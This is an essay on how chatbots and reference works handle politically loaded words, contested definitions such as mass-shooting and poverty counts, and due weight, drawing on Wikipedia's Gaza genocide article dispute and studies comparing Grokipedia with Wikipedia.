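The name of Northern Ireland's second city shows how a word can be partisan without describing anything. Unionists generally call it Londonderry and nationalists call it Derry. Swapping one name for the other loses no information about the city, but most people there will guess a speaker's politics from the choice. This fits Väyrynen's account well, since nobody would think a place name means approval of the British state. Attribution doesn't help much, because "the city that unionists call Londonderry" is absurd in a weather forecast. A writer can use both names, or follow the name in the user's question.

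Abortion is harder, because the words also affect the argument. "Unborn child" suggests there is already a child with a child's claims on us. "Fetus" is the standard medical term, but opponents of abortion often think it makes killing sound like a procedure. A model can sometimes avoid both terms by writing "ending a pregnancy", though an opponent of abortion could reply that this leaves out what the dispute is about.

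Much of the trouble with "terrorist" and "massacre" comes from a lack of space. A newspaper headline may have room for only one noun, but a chatbot can usually describe the person or event instead. It lacks that room when a user asks for a title, a table or a one-word answer, so a developer looking for partisan wording should probably check those outputs first.

### The limits of attribution

Attribution lets a writer report a loaded word without adopting it. "Britain lists Hamas as a terrorist organisation" is true whatever one thinks of Hamas or Britain. But the writer still has to choose whom to quote. The BBC attributes the label to "the UK government and others", which include the United States and the European Union. Russia, China and Turkey have not listed Hamas. A reader who is told only about the governments that have listed it may think that governments agree.

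Governments also have their own reasons for choosing labels. Britain banned only Hamas's military wing until 2021, when it banned the rest of the organisation, so a description of Hamas's political leaders attributed to the British government would have changed that year even if they had done nothing new. Global Voices' *How do you feel about the terms terrorist, terrorism and terror?* explains why the international writers' network decided to avoid all three words. It cites the lack of a universal definition and governments' use of the terms against dissent, as in Ethiopia's case against a group of bloggers called Zone 9. A report that Ethiopia accused the bloggers of terrorism would be accurate, but it would also spread the accusation. A rule that favours official sources will tend to pass on states' labels, because states publish lists of banned groups and those groups rarely publish lists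 of their own.

Attribution can also make a settled fact look doubtful. If someone invited to a party replies, "I have to work," we understand that they aren't coming, because they would otherwise have no reason to mention work. Readers make a similar inference from "Israel says". They assume that a writer who could vouch for the claim would have stated it without attribution. Grom (2026), in *BBC Arabic using a terrorist as a source?*, accuses the BBC's Arabic service of exploiting this inference. One of Grom's examples is Ahlam Tamimi, whom an Israeli court convicted over the 2001 bombing of a Jerusalem restaurant and who has spoken openly about her part in it. Grom complains that the service presents what such people proudly admit as an accusation by Israel and the United States. If that is accurate, the service attributed the claim to the wrong people. It could have written "She has said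 that she helped to plan it", which attributes the claim without casting doubt on it.

A writer should attribute a label when informed people dispute it, and state the underlying facts directly when the evidence establishes them. "Human rights groups say that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing" is worse than "soldiers killed protesters in Beijing". The attribution looks more careful, but it makes the evidence seem weaker than it is.

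Describing a source can also cast doubt on its claims. News reports often attribute casualty figures to Gaza's "Hamas-run" health ministry. The description is true, and readers learn from it that the source has an interest in the numbers. Safa reports an interview in which Stephen Sackur, who presented the BBC programme *HardTalk* until 2025, said that editors always told journalists to describe Hamas as a terrorist group when they cited the ministry's figures. This is one former presenter's account at second hand, and it is hard to reconcile with the BBC's rule unless the journalists were attributing the label. Even an attributed label would encourage readers to discount the figures if it appeared beside every death toll.

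The fair procedure is to mention a source's interests whenever they might affect its reliability, whichever side the source is on. An army that reports how many fighters it has killed also has an interest in the number. Researchers can check whether a news outlet treats sides evenly by counting its word choices. Overton (2026), in *From ‘Israeli strikes’ to ‘Hamas-run’*, examined 26,838 BBC headlines on YouTube. The study compared how often they named Israel, Iran or Russia as carrying out an attack, and recorded when they attached labels such as "Hamas-run" to the institutions that reported deaths. A developer could count the same things in its model's answers.

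When the user asks about the word itself, substitution and attribution aren't enough. A model can't answer "Is Hamas a terrorist organisation?" by talking about gunmen, and a list of the governments that say yes and no would leave out what the user most needs to know. The model could say which governments have listed Hamas and which haven't, and add in its own voice that Hamas has deliberately killed civilians for political ends, which is what most people mean by terrorism. Someone who uses the word differently, perhaps to include what armies do, can then see where they disagree.

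## How the choice of categories changes the facts

A model can describe a single attack in a full sentence without using a loaded noun, but to count attacks, it must decide which ones belong together. Counting lost jobs or poor people requires the same kind of decision.

### Counting mass shootings

The Gun Violence Archive, a nonprofit, counted at least 407 mass shootings in the United States in 2025, according to preliminary figures in Bernama's *Over 40,000 People Shot In US In 2025* (2026). The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Public Shootings* (2026) lists 20 for the same year. The archive counts any incident in which four or more people are shot, not including the shooter. The institute counts only attacks in public or populated places where the attacker chose the victims and location at random or for their symbolic value, and it excludes gang violence and terrorism.

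In an earlier comparison, researchers at the Rockefeller Institute of Government set five databases side by side for 2023:

| Database | What counts | Incidents | Average killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun Violence Archive | Four or more people shot, anywhere | 659 | 1.1 |
| AP, USA Today and Northeastern University | Four or more people shot dead, anywhere | 39 | 5.2 |
| Rockefeller Institute's research consortium | Several victims of a public attack, with the exclusions above | 16 | 5.3 |
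| Mother Jones | Three or more people shot dead in public | 12 | 6.3 |
| The Violence Project | Four or more people shot dead in public | 8 | 8.0 |

The largest count of incidents is 82 times the smallest. If we multiply incidents by average deaths, the shootings the archive counted killed about 725 people and those the Violence Project counted killed 64, so the ratio falls to about 11 if a writer reports deaths instead of incidents.

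The choice of definition can also determine whether the count rises or falls. Between 2023 and 2025 the archive's count fell by 38 percent, while the institute's rose from 16 to 20. Someone could truthfully write either that mass shootings fell by more than a third or that they rose by a quarter, though a rise of four incidents could easily be chance.

Every definition has awkward cases. Whether a shooting meets a four-death threshold depends partly on how far the victims are from a trauma centre. In 1998 a gunman at Thurston High School in Oregon killed two students and injured 25 other people, which is too few deaths to count. The mass-killing count for 2025 likewise leaves out an attack on a Minneapolis church that killed two people and injured more than 20, as ASIS International's *2025 U.S. Mass Killings Decrease, But Don’t Expect a Permanent Downward Trend* (2025) notes. The archive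 includes shootings like these, but it also includes fights outside bars and murders within families, which have little in common with the 1999 attack at Columbine High School that many people probably think of when they hear "mass shooting".

### Adequate for whose purpose

Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, argue that choices like these can be adequate or inadequate for a purpose, but not true or false. They call decisions about what to represent and how to represent it "representational decisions", which include the choice of categories. Nobody calls a study design false, for example. A surgeon planning a city's blood supply needs something like the archive's count, since the wounded need blood whether or not a gang was involved. A legislator who wants to let courts take guns from people who threaten violence needs a count of planned attacks, because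 such a law can do little about a fight that gets out of hand.

Harvard and Winsberg's main example is a drug trial. A company can test a new arthritis drug against a placebo or against a drug that doctors already prescribe. If it chooses the placebo, the result may be true but not help a patient decide whether to switch drugs. They call the danger of making a choice that is inadequate for one's own purposes or other people's "representational risk". They use "inductive risk" only for the risk of endorsing something false. Better evidence reduces inductive risk, but even if the police kept perfect records of every shooting in 2025, the two organisations would still publish very different totals.

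A representation can also lead people to a false belief. Someone who reads "407 mass shootings" and imagines 407 attacks like Columbine is badly mistaken, although the number is correct. Harvard and Winsberg treat this as a harm that follows from a poor choice of representation, which suggests that whoever makes the choice should prevent the harm at that point. For a chatbot, that means putting the definition of "mass shooting" beside the number.

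The people who build a representation often have different purposes from the people who use it later. Health economists, for example, take figures from clinical trials that excluded patients with other illnesses and apply them to everyone. One told interviewers that he and a colleague had made up a model and its assumptions in a week to meet a deadline, and that people were still using the assumptions. A chatbot nearly always relies on representations that other people built for their own purposes. CNN (2025) has adopted the archive's definition of a mass shooting, so a model trained on news coverage may well repeat the archive's totals without anyone at the developer having considered the alternatives.

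### Mixed claims

The surgeon and the legislator need different numbers, but they needn't disagree about anything. Other categories are harder because people have to make a value judgment to define them at all. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls claims that use such categories mixed claims. A mixed claim has two features:

1. It is an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relation.
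2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment about what that variable is.

One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being in three main ways, as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with life overall, or as flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. A doctor in a war zone might score badly on the first and well on the third. Researchers who choose a questionnaire therefore take a view on what makes a life go well, even if they choose it only because their laboratory has always used it.

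A mixed claim would depend on a value judgment even if we were certain of the facts. Someone who had no doubt about how commuters feel would still have to decide whether feelings are what matters, so this problem is separate from the assertion threshold.

Alexandrova doesn't want to remove mixed claims from science. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, thought in 1961 that scientists could avoid value judgments by estimating how far something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. His advice would let a model write "by the official definition, poverty fell", which is useful. But people who ask about poverty usually want to know whether the poor are better off, and somebody still has to decide which standard comes closest to measuring that.

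She proposes three rules instead. Researchers should identify the value presuppositions in their methods, check whether those presuppositions are invariant to disagreement, and consult the relevant parties. The second rule can avoid a lot of argument, because if long commutes lower well-being on all three measures, nobody has to decide which measure is right before reporting the result. She also thinks the science can be legitimate without finding the true theory of well-being. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?* she bases its legitimacy on making the value judgments openly, with the relevant parties included and conflicts between values considered.

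Consultation is too slow for a developer to use for every category, but it could consult the relevant parties about the few dozen categories that come up most often in political questions. It would then have to decide who those parties are.

### Whether poverty fell in 2025

The US government publishes two poverty rates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026), the official rate fell from 10.7 percent in 2024 to 10.2 percent in 2025, the lowest on record. The supplemental rate was 13.1 percent in 2025, not statistically different from 2024.

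Mollie Orshansky of the Social Security Administration devised the official poverty measure in the early 1960s. She took the cost of a minimal food budget and multiplied it by three, because a 1955 survey had found that families spent about a third of their income on food. The government has since adjusted her poverty line only for inflation. The Census Bureau compares the line with a family's cash income before tax, which leaves out food assistance and tax credits.

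For the supplemental measure, statisticians base the poverty line on what families have recently spent on food, clothing, shelter, utilities, phone and internet, and adjust it for local housing costs. They add tax credits and benefits such as food assistance to a family's income, then subtract taxes, medical bills, childcare and the costs of working.

The two measures conflict most sharply over children. Both put child poverty in 2025 at 13.4 percent. This was a record low by the official measure, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Supplemental Poverty Measure Reveals That Child Poverty Hit Record Low in 2021*. It was nearly three times the 2021 low by the supplemental measure, according to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *New Child Poverty Data Reinforce the Powerful Impact of Economic Policies* (2021, updated September 2026). Between 2021 and 2025, child poverty fell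 by the official measure and rose steeply by the supplemental one. In 2021 Congress had temporarily enlarged the child tax credit and sent families stimulus payments. The official measure counts neither as income, so the official rate didn't reflect the help or its end.

The choice of measure also changes whether older people or children have the higher poverty rate. The rate for older people was 9.8 percent by the official measure, well below the children's rate, and 15.4 percent by the supplemental one, above the children's rate, largely because older people have the highest medical bills. An advocate for either group can therefore cite a government statistic that shows that group in greater need.

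People also disagree about what poverty is. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Official Poverty Measure and Anchored Supplemental Poverty Measure Show Poverty Rate Declined* explains that the supplemental rate stayed flat mainly because the poverty line rose, partly to reflect growth in families' spending on basic needs in earlier years. That adjustment added half a percentage point to the rate, or roughly 1.7 million people. An "anchored" version, which raises the 2024 line only for inflation, shows poverty falling from 13.0 to 12.6 percent. Whether those 1.7 million people are poor depends on a question no survey can settle, which is whether poverty means being unable to afford a fixed standard of living or falling too far behind other people.

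The measured poverty rate also depends on the year in which the poverty line is anchored. A Census Bureau working paper, *Simplifying SPM Poverty Thresholds* (2026), considers resetting the standard of living behind the line only once a decade. With a line anchored in 2020, the 2024 poverty rate would have been 11.3 percent instead of the published 12.9 percent, and poverty would have fallen by 26 percent since the Great Recession instead of 14 percent.

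People who disagree about the poverty line can still agree about much else. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that strongly criticises the Republican budget law of 2025, could have cited a statistic that showed no progress that year. After comparing all three measures, it concluded that the finances of lower-income families had probably improved.

### What the definition leaves to the evidence

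*Thick Concepts and Impartiality* (Risjord, Khalifa and Millson, 2025) argues, in reply to Alexandrova and others, that the values that shape a category need not shape every finding that uses it. Its example is hypersegregation, a term the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced in 1989 for cities where several kinds of racial segregation compound one another. Massey and Denton distinguished five kinds, gave each an index from 0 to 1, and called a group hypersegregated if it scored at least 0.6 on four of them. They chose these criteria partly because they thought segregation was harmful.

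One index measures how unevenly two groups are spread across a city:

D = ½ × Σ |xᵢ/X − yᵢ/Y|

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the numbers of minority and white residents in neighbourhood i, and X and Y are the totals for the city. Calculating D doesn't require an opinion about segregation. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, and 90 percent of its Black residents and 30 percent of its white residents live in the northern one. Then D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6, which means that 60 percent of the Black residents would have to move to be distributed across the two neighbourhoods in the same proportions as the white residents.

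Rima Wilkes and John Iceland found in 2000 census data that Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, Hispanic residents in two, and Asian and Native American residents in none. Risjord and colleagues argue that someone who dislikes the concept of hypersegregation may call these results irrelevant but isn't entitled to reject them. The count would have been worse if the researchers' values had changed it.

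This seems right, and it suggests that a model should attribute the definition and then state the result plainly. It can write "By the official measure, poverty fell in 2025" without adding "supporters claim". Attributing the definition doesn't make the numbers accurate. The survey behind the supplemental measure recorded about $42 billion in food assistance for 2025, while government records show about $96 billion, so the supplemental rate is probably somewhat too high, and both sides have reason to want that error corrected.

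### Heads, hours and teenagers

In the Seattle study of the minimum wage, hours in low-wage jobs fell by 9 percent and hourly pay rose by 3 percent. Total pay in those jobs therefore fell by about 6 percent (0.91 × 1.03 ≈ 0.94), which a count of jobs wouldn't show.

Hours aren't simply the better unit, though. A student who earns the same money in less time may be pleased, while a parent who needed the shifts is worse off. Calling the hours "lost" suggests that the workers wanted them. Alexandrova similarly argues that measuring unemployment requires a judgment about who counts as involuntarily out of work.

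Economists studying the minimum wage have often looked at teenagers because many of them earn close to the minimum, which makes an effect on employment easier to detect. Suppose a state has a million workers, 40,000 of them teenagers, and a higher minimum wage eliminates 800 teenagers' jobs and no others. Teenage employment falls by 2 percent and total employment by 0.08 percent. If employers replace the teenagers with 800 adults, total employment doesn't fall. An opponent of the policy will want to quote the drop in teenage employment, and a supporter will want to quote the figure for total employment.

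The economists had a good reason to study teenagers, but it doesn't give voters a reason to care only about teenagers. A model that changes "teenage employment fell by 2 percent" to "employment fell by 2 percent" has made a plain error. Even when a model reports the teenage figure correctly, using it to answer a question about the whole state is the kind of choice that Harvard and Winsberg warn about.

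### Listing, defaulting and asking

A model could list the figures under several definitions. This works well for two definitions, but the answer soon becomes unreadable with more. For the minimum wage, reporting effects on jobs and hours for teenagers, low-wage workers and everyone takes six figures, and separating short-run from long-run effects takes twelve. Giving only the range is no better, because "between 8 and 659 mass shootings" gives the reader almost no information. A list can also suggest that its entries have equal standing, and someone still has to choose which definitions to include.

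Using the official definition by default is much simpler. The developer commits to it before the figures come out, so the model can't choose whichever number suits one side. Readers can look up how statisticians produced the figure. An official category may also have practical consequences. For example, Bijou and Shrider (2026) note in *Poverty in the United States* that the official poverty measure helps determine who qualifies for several government programmes.

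But official categories reflect the values of the people who set them. Because the official poverty measure leaves out food assistance and tax credits, a government can raise or cut spending on either by billions without directly changing the poverty rate. Governments can also stop publishing figures. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *What to Watch for in Next Week’s Release of Census Data* reports that the Trump administration ended the long-standing collection of data on food insecurity, so a model that relied on that series has no current number to give. Some categories have no official count. Congress has defined a mass killing as three or more deaths in a public place, but the totals people quote come mostly from nonprofits, newspapers and universities.

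The third option is to ask users what they want the number for. If adequacy depends on purpose, this is the best way to find an adequate category, and it would serve the surgeon and the legislator well. Most users don't know there is a choice, so they won't raise it themselves, but someone who wanted a quick figure may find the question annoying. Users who want to win an argument will pick the definition that favors their side. When another program has called the model, there may be nobody to ask.

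A sensible default combines the three. The model can give the official figure, or the most widely used one if there is none, and name the definition in the same sentence. It can add a second figure when that would change the answer to the user's question, and ask about the user's purpose only when the right category depends on it. For poverty, it could write, "The official rate fell to 10.2 percent in 2025, but a broader measure that counts taxes, benefits and medical costs stayed at about 13 percent." Putting the official figure first still gives it an advantage, but readers learn that the two measures differ and roughly why.

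### Which category choices take a side

Many categories require a value judgment without taking a side, and a model can use them without comment. Someone had to decide that a shooter doesn't count among the victims and that childhood ends at 18, but neither side of the debates over guns or poverty objects to those choices. Changing a convention can also have little effect on the reported facts. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrected an error in the supplemental poverty lines and also changed their base from 83 to 82 percent of median spending. According to *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026), the corrected method changed the annual rates by at most 0.3 percentage points and didn't meaningfully alter the trend.

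Other choices of category determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose a user asks whether the larger child tax credit of 2021 reduced child poverty. The official poverty measure doesn't count tax credits as income, so using it would make the credit's critics right by definition. The credit couldn't have lifted any child out of poverty by that measure, however much money it gave the family. Here the model should use the supplemental measure, which counts both tax credits and earnings. Critics who think the credit discouraged parents from working can still make that case with it.

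It is harder to decide whether the poverty line should rise with other people's spending, because each answer has serious defenders and neither measure is neutral. The model should therefore give the results of both measures and explain the disagreement in a sentence.

Mass shootings are somewhere in between. Supporters of gun control usually find the archive's large total more useful, and opponents one of the small ones. But from 2023 to 2025 the large count fell and one of the small ones rose, so anyone using the large count would have had to switch databases to argue that the problem was getting worse. A developer that fixes its definition in advance can predict which side will prefer the total, but not who will prefer the trend.

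## How reference works decide what to include and stress

After a model has settled on its threshold, its words and its definitions, it still has to choose among dozens of true sentences about a minimum-wage increase. Encyclopedia editors have always had this problem. *Encyclopaedia Britannica* left the choice to expert authors and their editors, while Wikipedia, whose volunteers often disagree, wrote rules for it. OpenAI's instruction to divide attention among views according to how widely accepted and well supported by evidence they are closely resembles one of those rules.

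### Neutrality as a procedure

Under Wikipedia's original neutral point of view policy, editors were supposed to present ideas and facts in a way that both supporters and opponents could agree with. Because some ideologues would never agree, the aim was writing acceptable to "essentially rational people". An editor applying this standard to abortion has to guess what each side would accept and decide who is rational.

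The current policy relies much more on sources. Editors don't have to work out who is right about the minimum wage. They have to find out what reliable publications have said about it and report that in proportion. Four rules do most of the work:

- Editors may include a claim only if a reliable source has published it, however sure they are that it is true.
- Each view gets due weight, meaning space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Its popularity with Wikipedia's editors or the general public doesn't count.
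- Editors should avoid false balance. The article on the Earth doesn't offer a flat Earth as a second opinion, although people who believe in one have an article of their own.
- Editors state a claim in the encyclopedia's own voice if reliable sources don't seriously dispute it, and attribute opinions and seriously contested claims to whoever holds them. Attributing an undisputed fact is also a mistake.

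Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested a rule of thumb for due weight. If most experts hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should be able to name prominent supporters. A view that fails both tests probably doesn't belong in the article.

An editor who wanted to write that a minimum wage increase "eliminated few jobs" would soon find economists who disagree, and the rules would require the editor to attribute the claim. That requirement doesn't depend on the editor's views about wages. But the editor must still judge which sources are reliable and when a dispute is serious, and people's values can influence both judgments.

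### The article on genocide in Gaza

In December 2023 a volunteer created a Wikipedia article called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Editors renamed it "Gaza genocide" in July 2024, after two months of debate. By late 2025 its opening sentence described Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction" of the Palestinian people in Gaza without attributing the description to anyone (Semafor, *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality*, 2025). An administrator locked the page on 28 October 2025.

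On 2 November, Wales objected on the article's talk page, where editors discuss changes. A draft article for The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, quotes the exchange at length, though Wales worried that it might misrepresent his views. He argued that the Wikipedia article stated in Wikipedia's voice that Israel was committing genocide, "although that claim is highly contested", and that editors can't override the neutrality policy by consensus. He wanted editors to separate factual reporting on conduct and casualties from the legal description. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that Wales suggested writing that multiple governments, NGOs and legal bodies had described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description.

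The editors who replied to Wales were mostly unimpressed. One pointed to dozens of hours of discussion behind the existing text, and another told him to "show your homework". Several reminded him that, as Wilmot explains, he has no more say over articles than any other volunteer. One editor asked why the opinions of UN bodies and human rights scholars, which the editor considered largely impartial, should count the same as those of "obviously partisan" commentators and governments. Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands."

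Wales and his critics were applying the same policy, which requires attribution for seriously contested claims, but they disagreed about whose disagreement makes a claim contested. The genocide claim against Israel is clearly contested if governments count, since Israel, the United States and Germany all reject it, but much less so if only genocide scholars count, although some of them reject it too. The editors had a reason to discount governments, which have allies and enemies to consider, but that reason applies to governments that accuse Israel as well as those that support it.

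Even specialists' views can be hard to measure. In August 2025 the International Association of Genocide Scholars passed a resolution stating that Israel's actions met the legal definition of genocide. About 86 percent of those who voted supported it, but fewer than a third of the members voted. An editor could describe the supporters as an overwhelming majority of voters or as a minority of the membership, and the principle of due weight doesn't determine which description to use.

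Wikipedia editors can settle such arguments through a "request for comment", in which they post their positions and reasons. An uninvolved volunteer then closes the discussion, considering how many editors took each side and how well their arguments fit the policy. The Jewish Journal describes a 2024 request on whether an article could mention the genocide in Wikipedia's own voice before the International Court of Justice had ruled. The closer decided for inclusion on the strength of the arguments, adding that "it's not close", and discarded the argument that scholars had reached no conclusion. The decision rested on one volunteer's judgment, which the volunteer had to explain in public.

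The objection in 2025 did not change the article much. That December, 43 organisations, including the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group, protested against the interventions by Wales and Wikipedia's other co-founder, Larry Sanger. CAIR (2025) accused the two of bypassing the normal editing process and contradicting a broad consensus among genocide scholars. In November 2026 the article still had its title and still opened by describing a genocide in Wikipedia's own voice. Further down, it noted that Israel denies the charge and that some academics and countries dispute it. The court has yet to rule on South Africa's case against Israel.

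The practice that works best for other disputed labels is to state the underlying facts plainly and attribute the classification. Neither version does this. The article can establish from good sources that Israel's forces killed tens of thousands of people, destroyed hospitals and restricted food. Whether this was genocide depends on intent and on whether one uses the legal definition or a broader scholarly one. The existing opening settles that question for the reader. The wording Wales proposed leaves it open but doesn't show how opinion divides, so a reader could think genocide scholars were split as evenly as governments. A better sentence would attribute the word "genocide" and report, for each group, who accepts it and who doesn't.

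### Who ranks the sources

Under due weight, emphasis depends on reliable sources, so it matters a lot which sources count as reliable. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of publications they have often argued about, with ratings from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". In *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis count 880 web domains on the list and note that editors don't enforce it strictly.

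The list marks far more right-wing than left-wing outlets as sources to avoid. In Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026), Wales attributes this to quality and suggests that conservative billionaires should fund better media. Sanger, who left Wikipedia in 2002, thinks the editors are treating their own outlook as objective. The imbalance alone can't show who is right, because honest ratings would also be imbalanced if outlets on one side were less reliable.

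In *Fighting Misinformation on Social Media Using Crowdsourced Judgments of News Source Quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. This supports Wales's view in extreme cases, since both parties trusted mainstream outlets more than fabricated news. It is less useful for judging a serious conservative magazine that Wikipedia's editors dislike.

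A rating can also affect whose opinions count in a later dispute. In June 2024 Wikipedia editors declared the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that fights antisemitism, a generally unreliable source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, partly because they thought it conflates criticism of Israel's government with antisemitism. The rating means that the ADL's opinion of the Gaza article carries little weight in that article. The ADL complains in *Damage Done* (October 2026) that bias still shapes Wikipedia and that nobody has reviewed the work of editors Wikipedia banned. A month later, Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) described twenty years of attacks on the encyclopedia from the pro-Israel side.

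### Whether the procedure reduces slant

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School compared Wikipedia with Britannica in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018). They matched 3,918 pairs of articles on the same topics in American politics, then counted phrases that one party's members of Congress use much more than the other's. Republicans, for example, say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax". An article gets a negative slant score if it has more Democratic phrases and a positive one if it has more Republican phrases.

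Greenstein and Zhu defined bias as the size of the slant regardless of direction. An encyclopedia with one article at −0.2 and another at +0.2 has an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.2, because both articles are slanted.

About 73 percent of Wikipedia's articles contained at least one of the partisan phrases, compared with 34 percent of Britannica's, and Wikipedia's articles leaned further toward the Democrats on average. Much of the difference arose because Wikipedia's articles were longer and so had more room for such phrases. Bias per word was nearly the same. The gap between paired articles was smaller when volunteers had revised the Wikipedia article more often.

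That last finding seems to support the procedure, but an earlier study by the same two economists complicates it. In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), they followed about 28,000 articles and found that Wikipedia's early lean toward the Democrats shrank over its first decade. The average moved mainly because people added new articles that leaned the other way, while most existing articles kept roughly the slant they started with. A reader who looked up one topic would have gained little from this. Similarly, a chatbot developer who averages a model's slant over thousands of answers could find none even though individual answers are slanted.

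### An encyclopedia without editors

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok, on 27 October 2025. Musk had called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda". In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta, who studies online propaganda, describes Grokipedia as replacing deliberation with automation. The two encyclopedias cover many of the same subjects, so researchers can compare what Wikipedia's volunteer editors include with what a model includes.

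Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly all of them, within three days of the launch. Grok had openly adapted 56 percent from Wikipedia, and these were close to the originals. It had rewritten the rest more freely, and its sources were different:

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
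| Articles citing a "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, in the articles Grok rewrote freely | 0.9% | 11.7% |

The last two rows exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite about twice as many sources, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one. The comparison also uses Wikipedia's own ratings, so a critic of Wikipedia might read it as showing only that Grokipedia ignores Wikipedia's prejudices. Triedman also does contract work for a branch of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, as the paper discloses. But the result was similar with a separate set of scores that combines several expert ratings of news sites. Grokipedia also cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times, which even someone who doesn't share the politics of Wikipedia's editors could consider a mistake.

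Early studies of framing found smaller differences. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of 1,394 pairs of articles, summarises an earlier study of only six pairs, which found that both encyclopedias mostly framed topics in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly further to the right. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) measured how much of each article's introduction consisted of praise or controversy. The results were about the same in both encyclopedias for more than three quarters of the people and groups it covered, and the differences were concentrated in particular figures.

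A much larger study, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), found a clearer pattern when it compared Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. It used a classifier, a program that sorts text, to estimate the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is the average of the first probability minus the average of the second. For example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion in April 2019. Grokipedia reports the same event but begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The added phrase is accurate, and it moved the classifier's estimate that the author supports conservatives from almost zero to almost one.

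In February 2026, 89 percent of Republicans had a more conservative-sounding biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only 53 percent of Democrats did. Koch and Posztos explain the asymmetry by ideology. For the 1,022 politicians who had voting records in Congress, they used a standard score s, which runs from roughly −1 for the most liberal members to +1 for the most conservative. The difference in lean between the two encyclopedias was about

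0.067 + 0.227 × s.

This shift is zero when s is about −0.3. Many Democrats score close to that, so Democrats' biographies barely moved on average. A Democrat at −0.6 moves left by 0.07, and a Republican at +0.6 moves right by 0.20. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia spreads politicians further apart on the political spectrum instead of favouring a party, perhaps because Grok writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They also found no significant extra shift for Republicans whose races Musk's political committee had spent money on.

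The stretching seems real but uneven. The Republican in this example moves about three times as far as an equally partisan Democrat, because everyone also shifts 0.067 to the right. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing someone who has one. A fair biography of a conservative will contain conservative positions, and lean rises with the politician's score even on Wikipedia. The sentence about DeWine is better evidence of a difference in framing, because both encyclopedias were describing him signing the same law.

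### In proportion to what?

OpenAI's rule differs from Wikipedia's in one important way. Wikipedia measures a view's prominence in reliable sources and deliberately ignores how many people believe it. OpenAI tells its model to consider both "acceptance and evidential support". Suppose 45 percent of the public hold a view but only 5 percent of specialists do, and treat the specialists' opinion as a rough measure of the evidence. If a is the view's share of public acceptance and e its share of specialist support, a simple way to combine them is

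share of the answer = λ × a + (1 − λ) × e,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how much public acceptance matters. In a 400-word answer the view gets 180 words if λ is 1, 20 words if λ is 0, and 100 words if λ is a half. The choice of λ changes the answer more than most choices of wording would, and OpenAI doesn't specify it.

If "acceptance and evidential support" means that a view needs both, it would be natural to multiply its scores on the two standards rather than average them. The view would then score 0.45 × 0.05 and its rival 0.55 × 0.95. The view would get about 4 percent of the answer, or 17 words, which is less than it would get from the specialists alone.

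The public and specialists do sometimes disagree this way. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 57 percent of American adults thought genetically modified food was unsafe, compared with only 11 percent of members of a large scientific association. A model following OpenAI's instructions on factual questions would presumably favour the scientists' view. Questions like the minimum wage are harder because economists know more than the public about job losses but have no special authority on how many job losses a raise would justify.

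Sanger objects that by rejecting "false balance" Wikipedia takes sides regardless of how many people hold each view, which he calls the reverse of neutral. His objection is more persuasive about values than about facts. If most people are wrong about the safety of a food, their number is no reason to describe the evidence as balanced. But if most people take one side on whether euthanasia should be legal and most published ethicists take the other, an encyclopedia that counts only publications gives a small profession the most weight on a moral question.

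A developer could therefore use evidence to decide how the model describes factual claims, and acceptance to decide how much space it gives moral positions. Even a poorly supported factual belief may deserve space if many people hold it. Nearly half the people who ask about the view held by 45 percent probably believe it, and a reply that dismisses it in 20 words won't help them much. The model could spend 180 words explaining why people believe it and why specialists don't, without endorsing it.

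Someone still has to decide whose acceptance counts. A chatbot has users in nearly every country, and capital punishment or gay marriage has majority support in some and very little in others. If the model uses world opinion, its answers will seem strange almost everywhere. If it uses opinion in the user's country, people in two countries will get different accounts of the same moral question, and a minority with little support at home will get little space there. Wikipedia has a similar problem because each language edition has its own editors. In 2021 the Hebrew edition renamed its article on Israel's occupation of the West Bank, replacing "occupation" with "rule".

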